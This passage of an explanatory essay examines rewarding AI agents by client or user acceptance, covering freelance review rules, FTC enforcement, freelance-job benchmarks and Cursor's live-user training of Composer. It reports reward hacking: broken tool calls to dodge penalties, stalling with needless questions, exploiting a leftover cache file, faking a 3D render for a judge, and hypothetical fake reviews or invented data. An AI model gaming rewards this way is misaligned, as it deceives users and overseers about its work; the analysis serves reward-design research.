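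Fiverr is stricter about such requests. *Understanding feedback boosting and feedback manipulation* (Kesha, 2026), a post on Fiverr's community site, lists "If you had a good experience, please leave a review" as forbidden coaching. This request invites only satisfied clients to respond, so it can raise the average rating without changing anyone's opinion. Fiverr also forbids guilt-tripping, bribes and threats, and permanently bans users who buy reviews or place fake orders. Fiverr's *Our Community Standards* limits each person to one account for buying and selling, with an exception for team accounts.

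A full refund on Upwork hides a bad review but doesn't protect the freelancer's Job Success Score. An agent trained on its public reviews could therefore learn to refund its failures, while an agent trained on the score would gain nothing by doing so. If the reward also included earnings, the agent would lose the price of the job with each refund.

Upwork will also remove feedback if the client who wrote it asks. Upwork's *How to respond to or report feedback from a freelancer* prohibits pressure and bribery to change feedback, but a worker could still fix the problem and persuade the client to withdraw the review. This is good for the client, but it removes the failure from the record, as eBay's old withdrawal procedure did. Upwork doesn't judge whether feedback is accurate, so an unfair review usually stays unless its author changes their mind.

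Poor ratings can also stop the agent from working. Upwork's *How we use client feedback to maintain marketplace quality* says Upwork blocks a freelancer from taking new jobs after several clients express dissatisfaction. A developer who looked only at active agents would miss those that had failed badly enough to be blocked.

In the United States, fake reviews can also break federal law. The Federal Trade Commission's rule on consumer reviews, which took effect on October 21, 2024, prohibits writing fake reviews, paying for positive ones and suppressing negative ones. The FTC says courts can impose civil penalties for knowing violations. KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026) puts the maximum at $53,088 per violation, so 20 fake reviews could in principle lead to more than $1 million in penalties.

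Enforcement of the FTC's rule on consumer reviews began slowly. On December 22, 2025, the agency sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies about conduct such as paying employees to get five-star reviews from friends and family. Crowell & Moring's *Keeping it Real* (2025) calls the letters the FTC's first step in enforcing the rule. Inside Privacy's *Consumer Reviews Rule* reports that the Justice Department and the Illinois attorney general sued Premium Home Service and its owner on May 11, 2026, seeking civil penalties under the rule. In November 2026, the clothing retailer SHEIN agreed to pay $100 million to settle FTC claims about several practices, including suppressing negative reviews, according to Newsroom America.

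The FTC has been more lenient toward Rytr, a company that sold an AI tool for writing reviews. The agency reopened its settled case against Rytr and canceled the order (DLA Piper, 2025). This doesn't make it legal to post the reviews that such a tool produces.

It is less clear how the rule would apply to an agent on a freelance marketplace, because many clients there are firms rather than consumers, and a developer might not know that its agent had learned to buy reviews. The developer would still have good reason to check, because the agent's payment records would make it hard to claim ignorance.

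### Which tactics an agent could find

Trial and error can reinforce only what an agent sometimes does. An agent that writes thousands of proposals will vary their wording by chance, and training can then favor the wording that wins jobs. Chance is much less likely to lead the agent to open a second account, fund it, post a fake job, hire itself and leave a review, because no step before the last earns anything.

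| Tactic | What it needs | Could an agent find it by trial and error? |
|---|---|---|
| Polishing proposals | Only text | Yes, quickly, if the reward is being hired |
| Avoiding risky jobs | Only job choice | Yes, if it chooses its jobs |
| Stretching a contract past 90 days | Job choice and some persuasion | Yes, but slowly, because the benefit takes months |
| Asking for good ratings or for removal of bad ones | Persuasion | Yes, if it can message clients |
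| Moving work off the platform | Persuasion and another way to get paid | Only if the reward counts money earned elsewhere |
| Refunding unhappy clients | Money | Yes, if the reward is the public review and refunds cost the agent nothing |
| Buying reviews | Money and contact with reviewers | Unlikely by chance |
| Creating fake jobs | Money and extra accounts | Unlikely by chance |

An agent built on a language model could plan the whole scheme at once instead of finding it by chance, because its training text probably includes many descriptions of fake reviews. If the scheme worked even a few times, training would reinforce it. For such an agent, the main obstacle to buying reviews is a lack of access to payments and accounts. A developer can withhold both from an agent that installs graphics drivers, since the job requires neither.

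The developer can't easily stop the agent from writing to clients, because the agent may need to ask which version of the software the client uses. Platform bans are also weak protection during training. If the developer rewards each job separately and Fiverr bans the account a month after the agent pleads for five stars, the agent has already been rewarded for the plea. The developer would have to find the violation and take back the reward before training on that job.

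## Benchmarks built from freelance jobs that clients paid for

A developer can rule out begging, bribery and fake reviews by testing AI agents without clients, on jobs that human freelancers have already finished. Three benchmarks published in 2025 work this way: SWE-Lancer, from OpenAI; the Remote Labor Index, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI; and UpBench, from Upwork. All three use past payments to choose or weight jobs, but software tests, trained evaluators or experts with checklists grade the agents' work, which the original clients never see.

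### Where the jobs come from and who judges the work

SWE-Lancer contains more than 1,400 software tasks from Upwork, for which clients paid over $1 million. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of agent benchmarks, reports that the tasks range from small bug fixes to new features worth up to $32,000. In the coding tasks, automated tests run the agent's finished program to check that it works. Experienced engineers checked these tests three times. In the management tasks, the agent chooses among competing proposals for a job and gets credit if it makes the same choice as the original manager. This is the closest any of the three benchmarks comes to using a client's judgment, but the manager was judging other people's proposals, not the agent's work.

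The *Remote Labor Index* covers 240 projects, including product animations, floor plans, music and data dashboards. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 experienced Upwork freelancers and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. Every project has a written brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. Clients had paid for most of these projects, but the freelancers reported the prices themselves, and some estimated a fair price instead of reporting a real payment. Three trained evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote.

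UpBench has 322 jobs, and Upwork could verify the payments from its own records. Freelancers with a Job Success Score of 100% turned each job post into a checklist of 5 to 20 criteria, then marked each agent's work as pass or fail on every criterion. Upwork publishes the results as its Human+Agent Productivity Index.

| | SWE-Lancer | Remote Labor Index | UpBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Over 1,400 software tasks | 240 projects in 23 fields | 322 jobs in eight fields |
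| Main filter | Issues the client offered to freelancers | No client contact, no teamwork, output that evaluators can view at once | Simple fixed-price jobs with one milestone |
| Role of the price | Adds up to the agent's "earnings" | Adds up to "dollars earned", beside the main score | Shows that the job was real; also adds up to a total value |
| Judge | Automated tests, or a match with the manager's choice | Majority of three trained evaluators | Expert freelancer with a checklist |

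When a benchmark leaves the client out, agents do the same jobs under the same grading rules, so none can gain by finding lenient clients, and the graders have no reason to fear retaliation. But the benchmark also loses what the client knows. For example, a firm that buys a list of sales contacts soon finds out whether the people on it exist and answer their email, while a grader who sees only the list may not.

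A past payment is also weaker evidence of quality than it seems, since it may have been released automatically. In *Tendem*, Toloka Team (2025) hired Upwork freelancers for 94 newly written tasks and had experts grade the results without knowing who had produced them. The experts rated 53.2% of the freelancers' results good, 25.5% mediocre and 21.3% bad. Toloka sells a competing service, preferred the cheapest acceptable applicants and used one grader per task, so these figures may understate the quality of freelance work. They still suggest that benchmark designers shouldn't assume finished freelance work is good just because someone paid for it. Mazeika and colleagues checked each freelancer's work against the brief before including it.

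### Checklists and overall judgments

Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed checklists first. They found that work could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in fields like design, where it is hard to write down what makes work good.

In one of UpBench's sample jobs, for example, a client wanted a web page of about 1,600 words translated into fluent Italian. Upwork published seven criteria for the job, which cover details such as the links, file format, layout and word count. None of them measures whether the translation is accurate or reads well, so a clumsy translation could pass all seven.

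The Remote Labor Index instead asks evaluators for one overall judgment from the point of view of a "reasonable client". They read the brief, look at the freelancer's work, and give the agent's work one of three grades:

1. It is worse than the freelancer's work, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It fulfills the brief as well as the freelancer's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
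3. It is acceptable and also better than the freelancer's work.

The main score, the automation rate, is the percentage of projects graded 2 or 3. Evaluators excuse small flaws in the agent's work if the freelancer's work has similar ones. They may spend up to about 20 minutes on a project, but can stop as soon as they find a fatal problem.

A real client has no finished version to compare the work with and may expect less for $50 than for $5,000. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) also points out that little is known about how evaluators are helped to think like paying customers, so the evaluators might judge by superficial features.

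Mazeika and colleagues report 94.4% agreement among evaluators, but at the time the agents failed more than 97% of the projects. Two evaluators who each rejected 97% of the work at random would agree on about 94% of it (0.97² + 0.03² ≈ 0.94). The agreement rate therefore can't show whether evaluators could recognize acceptable work.

The audits by Mazeika and colleagues are better evidence. They rechecked every piece of work that evaluators had accepted. Two of the researchers also graded agents' work on 50 randomly chosen projects and found none that evaluators had wrongly rejected. With a sample of 50, the true rate could still be as high as 5.8%, more than twice the best agent's score at the time. They expect evaluators to agree less often as agents' work improves and its faults become harder to spot.

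UpBench's graders have less room for judgment. Upwork told the people writing the checklists to avoid words like "professional" and "high-quality", and to choose criteria that a grader could check in a minute or two. It told the graders to apply the criteria exactly as written. Each criterion is critical, important, optional or a pitfall (something to avoid), and a job counts as complete only if the work passes every critical and important one. An agent with an independent 95% chance of passing each of ten such criteria would complete the job only about 60% of the time.

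Checklists can also fail good work. In another of the sample jobs, a client asked for a 500-word medical blog post, but one of the critical criteria requires 621 words. Others require an exact title and three mentions of a particular doctor. The checklist's author seems to have copied these details from a particular finished post. A grader who applied them literally would reject a good post of the length the client asked for.

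Yi and colleagues acknowledge that their checklists miss some things that affect whether a client accepts work, such as taste, polish and communication. They didn't measure how often two graders would agree. Rabinovich (2025), in *Upwork’s New Human+Agent Productivity Index Reveals Up to 70% Boost*, says a project the index counts as complete may not be as good as what a human professional delivered.

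Tests by Epoch AI, a research group, suggest that even recent models can get most items on a checklist right and still produce work that an employer wouldn't accept. Epoch tested models on its own staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best ones, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average on Epoch's checklists. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including newer versions of both, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

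### How far the scores have risen

SWE-Lancer's first scores, from early 2025, are now out of date. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 26.2% of the coding tasks and 44.9% of the management tasks, which together would have earned it about $403,000.

UpBench's published results are also for older models. On the first attempt, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 39.8% of the jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro 19.9% and GPT-5 19.6%. When graders explained what was wrong and the agents tried again, the completion rates rose to 51.2%, 32.3% and 33.5%. Upwork's headline boost of "up to 70%" is GPT-5's relative gain, equivalent to about 14 percentage points. Yi and colleagues didn't give the agents a second attempt without feedback, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempt.

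GPT-5 completed 19.6% of the jobs on UpBench but only 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index. The index's projects are much bigger, taking freelancers a median of 11.5 hours, and its grading is also different, so it's unclear from the two scores how much of the gap comes from each difference.

The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). Claude Fable 5 achieved the higher score but was tested on only 218 of the 240 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluation was finished, The Decoder reported in *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. If Fable 5 had failed all the missing projects, it would have scored 14.6%. The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page has since listed it at 15.8%, followed by Opus 4.8 at 8.33% and GPT-5.5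 at 6.25%. These results predate Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

Part of the increase may come from giving the agents more resources. In the first round, sessions lasted an hour by default, and agents spent an average of $2.34 on each project. The later agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* also describes a second agent that criticized the work as a demanding client would, so that the first could revise it. But resources don't explain the whole increase, since Brand and Burnham report that Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even though agents already had more time and software when it was tested.

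### Which jobs get in

The three benchmarks mostly contain jobs that a freelancer finished and a client paid for, so they aren't a random sample of what clients want done. They leave out projects that the client canceled, disputed or never managed to define. A good freelancer might have warned the client that such a project wouldn't work, or asked what the client really needed. The Remote Labor Index doesn't test this, because its instructions forbid agents from asking questions.

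UpBench has the narrowest selection of jobs. Upwork chose simple, well-defined jobs that agents had a reasonable chance of completing. About 90% had budgets between $10 and $200, and Rabinovich says such jobs make up less than 6% of the value of work on Upwork. An agent's results on UpBench therefore show little about how it would do on the rest. Upwork also excluded jobs whose price changed, so the benchmark probably has few of the more informative payments, such as those with a bonus or a deduction.

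SWE-Lancer's tasks may also be easier to hand to an outsider than most software jobs. The UK Government BEIS's *SWE-Lancer* page describes a version with 463 tasks, all from the code of one company, Expensify. Before Expensify offered a reward for fixing a problem, its staff considered whether an outside programmer could handle it. In one discussion quoted by naterush, a forum user, someone asked whether an issue felt "well-contained enough for you to bounty it". Problems that required deep knowledge of the company's software were less likely to pass this check.

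The Remote Labor Index excludes content writing because AI could already do many of those jobs, which made them less useful for measuring progress. Including them would probably have raised agents' scores. The benchmark also excludes work that evaluators couldn't view in a web browser, such as desktop software, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. The remaining projects are weighted heavily toward video, design and 3D modeling, and cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. A score of 15.8% therefore applies only to this selection of projects, and the share of all online freelance work that agents can do could be higher or lower.

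The freelancers introduced a further bias by choosing which past projects to sell. They probably offered work they were proud of, which would set the human standard above the quality a typical client gets.

### Adding up the dollars

SWE-Lancer and the Remote Labor Index also report how much money an agent would have earned if it had received the freelancer's full price for each success. This makes the results easy to picture, but it gives a few expensive jobs a lot of weight. Suppose a benchmark has nine jobs worth $200 each and one worth $5,000:

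| | Jobs completed | Share of jobs | Dollars earned | Share of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | All nine $200 jobs | 90% | $1,800 | 26% |
| Agent B | Only the $5,000 job | 10% | $5,000 | 74% |

Agent A is more useful to nearly every client, but agent B earns almost three times as much. The first Remote Labor Index results showed the same pattern on a small scale. GPT-5 "earned" $1,180 by completing about four projects, more than the $858 Grok 4 "earned" by completing about five.

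The imbalance could become much larger as agents improve. The most expensive project in the index is priced at $22,500, which is nearly 16% of the $143,991 total and as much as 112 projects at the median price of $200. If evaluators misjudged that project, or the freelancer misremembered its price, an agent's total could change by more than dozens of ordinary successes would add. UpBench's totals are less uneven because its budgets vary less.

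A job's price is a poor guide to how much skill an agent shows by completing it, which weakens the case for weighting jobs by price. In the Remote Labor Index, prices rise with the hours freelancers spent, with a correlation of 0.785 on logarithmic scales. But the Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates don't fall on projects that took people longer. Agents still have difficulty with some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and can finish some long coding jobs in minutes.

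"Dollars earned" also doesn't account for what the agent spends on projects it fails. If Opus 4.8 had used its full $50 budget on every project and succeeded on 8.33% of them, each success would have cost $600, three times the median price. The real figure is lower, because the Center set the limit high enough that most projects wouldn't reach it. The total also doesn't measure whether an agent could win the jobs or get a client to pay. Simulated job markets come closer to testing that.

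The share of jobs completed is easier to interpret when comparing agents. A developer who cares about expensive work could report that share separately for cheap and expensive jobs.

### Turning grades into rewards

Upwork's UpBench also stores the graders' written comments with each job for future research on training agents, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments determine the reward. Yi and colleagues compare the graders to "externalized reward models" and suggest rewarding agents for meeting individual criteria.

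The comments could be valuable because an agent told that half its links are broken has more to learn from than one told only that it failed. A checklist also gives partial credit, which matters when success is rare. If an agent has a 2.5% chance of completing a project on each attempt, eight attempts will all fail 82% of the time. When that happens, a reward only for complete success scores all eight the same, but a reward for each criterion lets the training procedure favor the attempt that met the most criteria.

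A checklist that works reasonably well for measuring agents can reward shortcuts when it is used to train them. One UpBench job asks for the names and email addresses of marketing managers at US companies that make mobile apps. The checklist requires the addresses to be present and "syntactically valid", which means they must have the form of an email address but don't have to reach anyone. An agent could invent a plausible address for every manager and pass this criterion, while an honest agent that left a blank when it couldn't find an address would fail. Training on this grade would favor inventing addresses.

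Adding a criterion for accuracy helps only as far as graders can check it. Another UpBench job asks for a spreadsheet of bank branches copied from a website. The criteria require that the data match the website and that no required field be blank. Suppose the website has no phone number for 50 of 5,000 branches, and the agent makes those numbers up. A grader who checks 20 rows at random has an 18% chance of finding an invented number, so the agent passes 82% of the time. If it leaves the fields blank instead, it always fails when the grader looks for empty cells. In Yi and colleagues' published procedure, the agent also receives the checklist with the job, so it knows which faults the grader will look for.

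Automated software tests cost less to repeat than human grading, but they have a similar weakness. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), agents working on 18 real programming tasks often wrote code that worked but that a project couldn't easily use as it was, because of missing tests, poor formatting or other quality problems. These were early-2025 agents, and newer ones may write cleaner code, but tests that check only whether code works would not reward them for it.

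The overall judgments in the Remote Labor Index are harder to exploit item by item, but each evaluation took 11.4 minutes on average. At that rate, if a training run produced 10,000 pieces of work and three people judged each one, they would need about 5,700 hours. A developer would naturally want to use an AI judge instead.

The Center for AI Safety built such a judge. It opened the agent's and the freelancer's files, compared them, and decided whether a client would accept the agent's work. The Center adjusted its strictness so that it accepted about as much work from older models as human evaluators did. It then tried the judge on two newer models:

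| Model | Work accepted by human evaluators | Work accepted by the AI judge | Minimum share of the AI judge's acceptances that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 65% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 56% |

The last column follows from the other two if the human evaluators were right. Even if the judge accepted everything the evaluators accepted, they rejected most of the work it accepted, so as a reward signal it would have reinforced more bad work than good. The Center found that the judge still ranked models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so it could help a developer choose between models.

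One of GPT-5.5's projects shows what an agent might learn from such a judge. The client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures made from it. GPT-5.5 made a crude model and used an image generator to make an attractive picture separately. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI judges are still bad at operating 3D software. This is the same problem as the hidden error message in the server example. Human evaluators can also miss such tricks, especially within a 20-minute limit.

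The agent that criticizes work before submission poses a milder version of this risk. The working agent revises until the critic approves the work or the money runs out, so it may learn during the job what the critic misses. In the Remote Labor Index, fooling the critic doesn't raise the score by itself because human evaluators make the final decision, but it would raise the reward if a developer used the critic's approval as the reward signal.

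A developer who trains on checklists or an AI judge should therefore keep some jobs out of training and have people judge the agent's work on each one as a whole. If the agent's checklist scores rise but people don't rate its work higher, the agent is probably learning to satisfy the checklist without doing better work. The jobs must also be new to the agent, so that it can't rely on memorized corrections. The Remote Labor Index keeps 230 of its 240 projects private for this reason, and Upwork plans to keep adding new jobs to UpBench. For a few of the new jobs, Upwork could also ask the clients whether they would have paid for the agent's version.

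## Cursor's coding agent, trained on what its users did next

Benchmark graders have to guess whether a client would have accepted an agent's work. Cursor, which makes an AI tool for writing software, could see what its customers did with the work, and it trained its coding agent, Composer, on their reactions. SpaceX has since bought the company for $60 billion, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. The tool is now called Grok Build, as Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.

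Cursor's coding agent is the closest documented case to an AI freelancer trained on clients' acceptance. The main difference is that Cursor's customers pay for a subscription rather than releasing a payment each time they accept a change. They still have a reason to check the code, because they have to work with it afterward.

### A new version every five hours

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a repeating cycle:

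1. Cursor releases a version of Composer to users who let the tool choose a model for them.
2. The software on users' computers records how they respond to the agent's work.
3. Cursor converts these responses into rewards, using billions of tokens (word fragments) of interaction.
4. The training procedure updates the model using these rewards.
5. Cursor tests the new version to check that it hasn't become noticeably worse.
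6. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and the cycle starts again.

The whole process takes about five hours, so the rewards describe the behavior of the version being trained. Jackson and colleagues expect older data to increase the risk of pushing a behavior past the point where it helps. A freelance agent would have trouble matching this speed, because Cursor could release about 67 more versions during Upwork's 14-day review period.

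Cursor trains Composer mainly in simulated coding environments, but it finds users much harder to simulate than computers. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says a model can also sometimes detect that its environment is simulated, and then tries tricks to get a better reward there.

Before each release, Cursor runs tests that include CursorBench, which it built from its own engineers' coding sessions, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). These tests protect against a sudden drop in ability but could miss a slow one. If each version scored 0.1 points lower than the last, no single release would look alarming, but the score could fall by more than three points in a week. Comparing every new version with a fixed older one would reveal the decline.

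### What the reported gains measure

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which give different versions to different users at the same time:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit persists in the user's code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (how long the user waits) | −10.3% |

The design is good because how easy users are to please doesn't affect which version they get. But Jackson and colleagues don't give starting levels, sample sizes or margins of error. If users had been dissatisfied with 10% of responses, for example, the new figure could be 9.7% if the change is relative, or 6.9% if it is in percentage points.

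In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe how Cursor measures quality in such tests. Its "Keep Rate" is the fraction of the agent's proposed changes that remain in the user's code after fixed periods of time. A language model also reads the user's replies to judge whether the user was satisfied, which is likely if they move on to the next feature and unlikely if they paste in an error report.

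These signals are better than acceptance alone because they reflect what happened next, but they still depend on what the user noticed. Someone who moves on to the next feature may not have found the bug yet, and code may survive only because nobody has opened the file again. Users can also delete good code because their plans changed.

An agent could also raise its Keep Rate by writing more code. If it writes 100 lines and the user replaces 20, the rate is 80%. If it adds 100 harmless but unnecessary lines that the user doesn't bother to delete, the rate rises to 90%. Cursor's simulated training counters this by rewarding concise code, but a developer who used only the Keep Rate wouldn't have that protection.

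None of the three gains shows that the code became more correct, more secure or easier to maintain, or that users finished more work. The first two are probably close to what Cursor rewarded, so they show that training changed the behavior as intended, which is weaker evidence than an improvement in something Cursor hadn't trained for.

### Broken tool calls

Composer reads files and runs commands by making tool calls, which are structured requests to other software. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it avoided a negative reward when the example was discarded.

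Suppose a task gives the agent a 20% chance of success, with a reward of +1 for success and −1 for failure. An honest attempt averages

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6

while a broken call has no effect on training at all. Jackson and colleagues don't give Cursor's training formula, but under standard methods this is enough to favor the broken call. Training makes honest attempts at the task less likely because they usually score badly. The agent still has to do something, so the one response that training never discourages becomes more common.

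The problem is harder to avoid with real users because each request usually gets one response and one verdict, as RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* points out in describing an open imitation of Cursor's method. In a simulation, the agent can attempt the same task several times, and training can compare the attempts. Because a hard task lowers the score of every attempt, the comparison doesn't penalize the agent for trying it.

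Discarding the failures also makes the results look better. Imagine 1,000 tasks, of which 700 are easy (90% success) and 300 are hard (20% success):

| | Agent attempts everything | Agent breaks its calls on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Examples left in the data | 1,000 | 700 |
| Tasks completed | 690 | 630 |
| Success rate in the data | 69% | 90% |
| Average reward in the data | 0.38 | 0.80 |

The agent completes 60 fewer tasks, but its recorded success rate rises by 21 percentage points. A developer who looked only at the remaining examples would think the agent had improved a lot.

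Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. In the 20% case, a broken call would then earn −1, which is worse than the −0.6 average for trying.

Developers must also choose whether to discard attempts that run past a length limit. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* cites one study in which discarding them made outputs grow too quickly, and another in which it made short and medium-length answers more accurate. Cursor saw no benefit from discarding overlong attempts in small trials and kept them.

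It is safer to discard an example only when the agent could not have caused the problem. The error categories Heule and Katz describe could help, since they separate outages at outside vendors from the model's mistakes. But discarding examples with outages still isn't entirely safe if the agent can choose to call an unreliable service whenever a task looks hard.

On a freelance marketplace, the equivalent of discarded examples would be canceled, refunded and unrated jobs, which a developer might drop because they have no final payment or rating. An agent that couldn't get the graphics drivers to work could then learn to suggest canceling the contract, offer a refund, or let the conversation lapse so that the client never left a rating. Cursor doesn't train on freelance jobs, so this is an inference from its experience.

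To prevent this, the developer's data would include every job the agent started. A refund or cancellation would count as a failure unless the client clearly caused it, for example because the client's firm had dropped the project. Unrated jobs are harder to score, because counting them as failures rewards an agent for pestering satisfied clients for ratings, a problem shared by the effective percent positive on eBay.

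### Questions instead of edits

The second reward hack was less obvious because it resembled good behavior. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but Jackson and colleagues report that a quirk in the reward meant "the incentive never reverses". Without intervention, the agent would have made far fewer edits.

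With the same rewards as before, and zero for asking a question, editing has a higher expected reward than asking only if the edit has more than a 50% chance of success. Below that, the agent always expects more reward from asking another question, even if the user has already answered three.

Cursor noticed the falling editing rate through monitoring and changed the reward function until the rate stabilized. Jackson and colleagues don't say what they changed. One possible fix is to score the whole task, with a small penalty for each question and a full penalty if the agent never makes a requested edit. Suppose the penalty for a question is 0.2. If the answer would raise the chance of a good edit from 50% to 80%, the expected reward rises from 0 to 0.6 before the penalty, so the agent should ask. If the answer would raise the chance only from 80% to 85%, the expected reward rises by 0.1,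 so the agent should just make the edit.

Penalizing an agent for not editing could teach it to change code when the user only wanted an explanation. Cursor has separate tests for this and for how its models handle ambiguous requests. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) addresses the problem in the training data. About 21% of its roughly 64,000 reinforcement-learning examples involve no edit, including 5,705 where the user wants none and 2,347 where the request is ambiguous or gives too little information. With this mix, the model can learn when to leave code unchanged without learning that doing so is always safe.

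Just as Cursor's agent asked questions instead of editing, a freelance agent would probably learn to decline hard jobs or narrow their scope, though this is again an inference. In the server job, the agent could offer to install the drivers but tell the client that testing them with the machine-learning software would be a separate contract. If the developer judges the work against the reduced contract, the agent gets a full score for an installation that may be useless. The developer should keep the client's original post and judge the result against that as well.

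Declining a job is different because it can be the most helpful thing an agent does. If the agent has a 20% chance of success, the client is better off hiring someone else, so an honest refusal should carry a smaller penalty than a failure. With a penalty of 0.2 for declining, the agent would do best to accept jobs where its chance of success is above 40%. A broken tool call should get the full penalty, because it leaves the user without either the work or a clear warning to look elsewhere.

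### Whether real users make cheating harder

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users, because the agent can exploit faults anywhere in the system that collects and scores their responses. But they argue that it is also "harder for the model to get away with", because real users want their work done and will object to cheating that would simply earn a higher score in a simulation. Developers can then treat each attempted hack as a bug report.

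Some cheats exist only because of how developers build a simulation. For one kind of synthetic task, Cursor removes a feature from working software and asks the agent to rebuild it. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the agent once found a leftover cache file and used it to work out what a deleted function had looked like. When a user asks for a feature that has never existed, there is no deleted code to recover.

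Real users also catch failures that appear quickly. If the agent adds a button that crashes the program, the user will probably click it, paste in the error and ask for a fix. Users' feedback on Composer's edits usually arrives within an hour, soon enough for training to penalize the behavior that caused the complaint.

But both of Composer's hacks frustrated users, who could see immediately that they had asked for an edit and got a broken tool call or another question instead. The hacks worked because Cursor's system discarded the example in the first case and didn't penalize the missing edit in the second. Demanding users help only if their complaints affect the reward. Jackson and colleagues also write that optimizing a reward that "truly captures what users want" leads to a better model, but it's uncertain whether the reward does capture that.

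Cursor's monitoring caught the problem with the questions. Monitoring can also work in simulations, where Cursor used it to find the cache-file trick. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards for coding agents, reports that adding a quality judge and monitoring the agent's behavior cut the rate of tasks solved by cheating from 28.57% to 0.56% on three versions of a coding benchmark. The developer's own checks may matter more than whether the user is real.

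Cursor's argument is weakest for defects that users discover late. An agent might write payment software that normally works but charges the customer twice if the connection drops at the wrong moment. The user tries it, sees a successful payment and moves on. If the fault appears 90 days later, Cursor could have released 432 newer versions by then, and training would already have reinforced whatever led to the faulty code. If handling dropped connections takes longer and makes the code harder to read, rewards based on users' quick reactions could even favor code that doesn't handle them.

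High acceptance rates don't rule this out. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) cites research in which project maintainers merged 83.8% of 567 code changes written by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but notes that this doesn't show whether quality declines as a team builds up such changes over months.

A developer can wait longer before giving the reward, but the model will have changed by then, and Cursor has good reason to want fresh data. It would be more practical to train on quick signals and use slower ones to check the results. Rollouts, a bot that Lalkaka introduces in *Bots for the last mile*, follows a code change into live use and flags anything the change makes worse. Such records could show whether code changes from one version of an agent cause more trouble later than those from another, even if the records arrive too late for training.

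According to ZenML's *Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation and Agent-Based Development Tools*, members of Cursor's team have discussed other slow signals, including whether users switch to a different model or stop using the product. These could reflect disappointment that wouldn't show up in any single edit, but users also leave because of prices or a competitor's new release.

### What changes when tasks get longer

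Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for longer in the background, returning to the user only every few hours or less often. Feedback would be rarer but "crisper", because the user would judge a complete result rather than one edit. This would bring Composer closer to freelance work, where a client judges the finished job.

With a tenth as many feedback judgments, random error in their average would grow by a factor of about 3.2 (the square root of ten), so each judgment would need to be about a third as noisy to compensate.

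A single verdict on a long task also gives little information about where the agent went wrong. Cursor gives the example of an agent that tries to use a nonexistent tool and then makes hundreds of valid calls, so the mistake hardly affects the final reward. For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and trained the model to act as it would have with the hint. This makes the training signal more precise, but someone or something has to find the mistake first, so the method wouldn't help with a defect that nobody has noticed.

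Users also probably don't judge long tasks more accurately. They can read a 20-line edit, but after several hours of agent work they may only try the finished feature a few times. Their ratings would then show more clearly whether the feature seems to work, but less about the quality of the code. The gap between visible and true value could grow even as the ratings became less noisy.

Cursor's later announcements don't report how well rewards from live users work on long tasks. SpaceX's AI unit released Grok 4.5, which it had trained with Cursor, on July 8, 2026, as Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026). Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says the training data included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including exchanges between developers and agents, but the reinforcement learning it describes used purpose-built environments. *Introducing Grok 4.6* describes reinforcement learning on a wide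 range of agent tasks, and *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a longer run weighted toward problems that take many hours. Neither of these two mentions rewards from live users, though Cursor may still use them.

Cursor also disclosed that a copy of its code had accidentally entered Grok 4.5's training data, giving the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench. A developer that uses a benchmark to catch side effects of live training has to keep the benchmark's answers out of the training data, including data collected from the developer's own staff.

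### Training on the user's corrections

The Qwen Team also extracts training signals from users' messages and actions, calling users "the most faithful verifiers." It reports improvements on five internal coding benchmarks, including 13.3 percentage points on one. These gains are more convincing than Cursor's in one respect, because they were measured on separate tests rather than by the user reactions themselves.

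In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion model on the code that developers at Tencent Cloud finally wrote. When the model suggests code to fill a gap, the system stores the text on either side. Once the developer moves to another file or changes the surrounding text, the system treats whatever is in the gap as the right answer. A second model trims this to the length of a single suggestion. Training on these answers raised the acceptance rate for suggestions from 25.7% to 35.7%.

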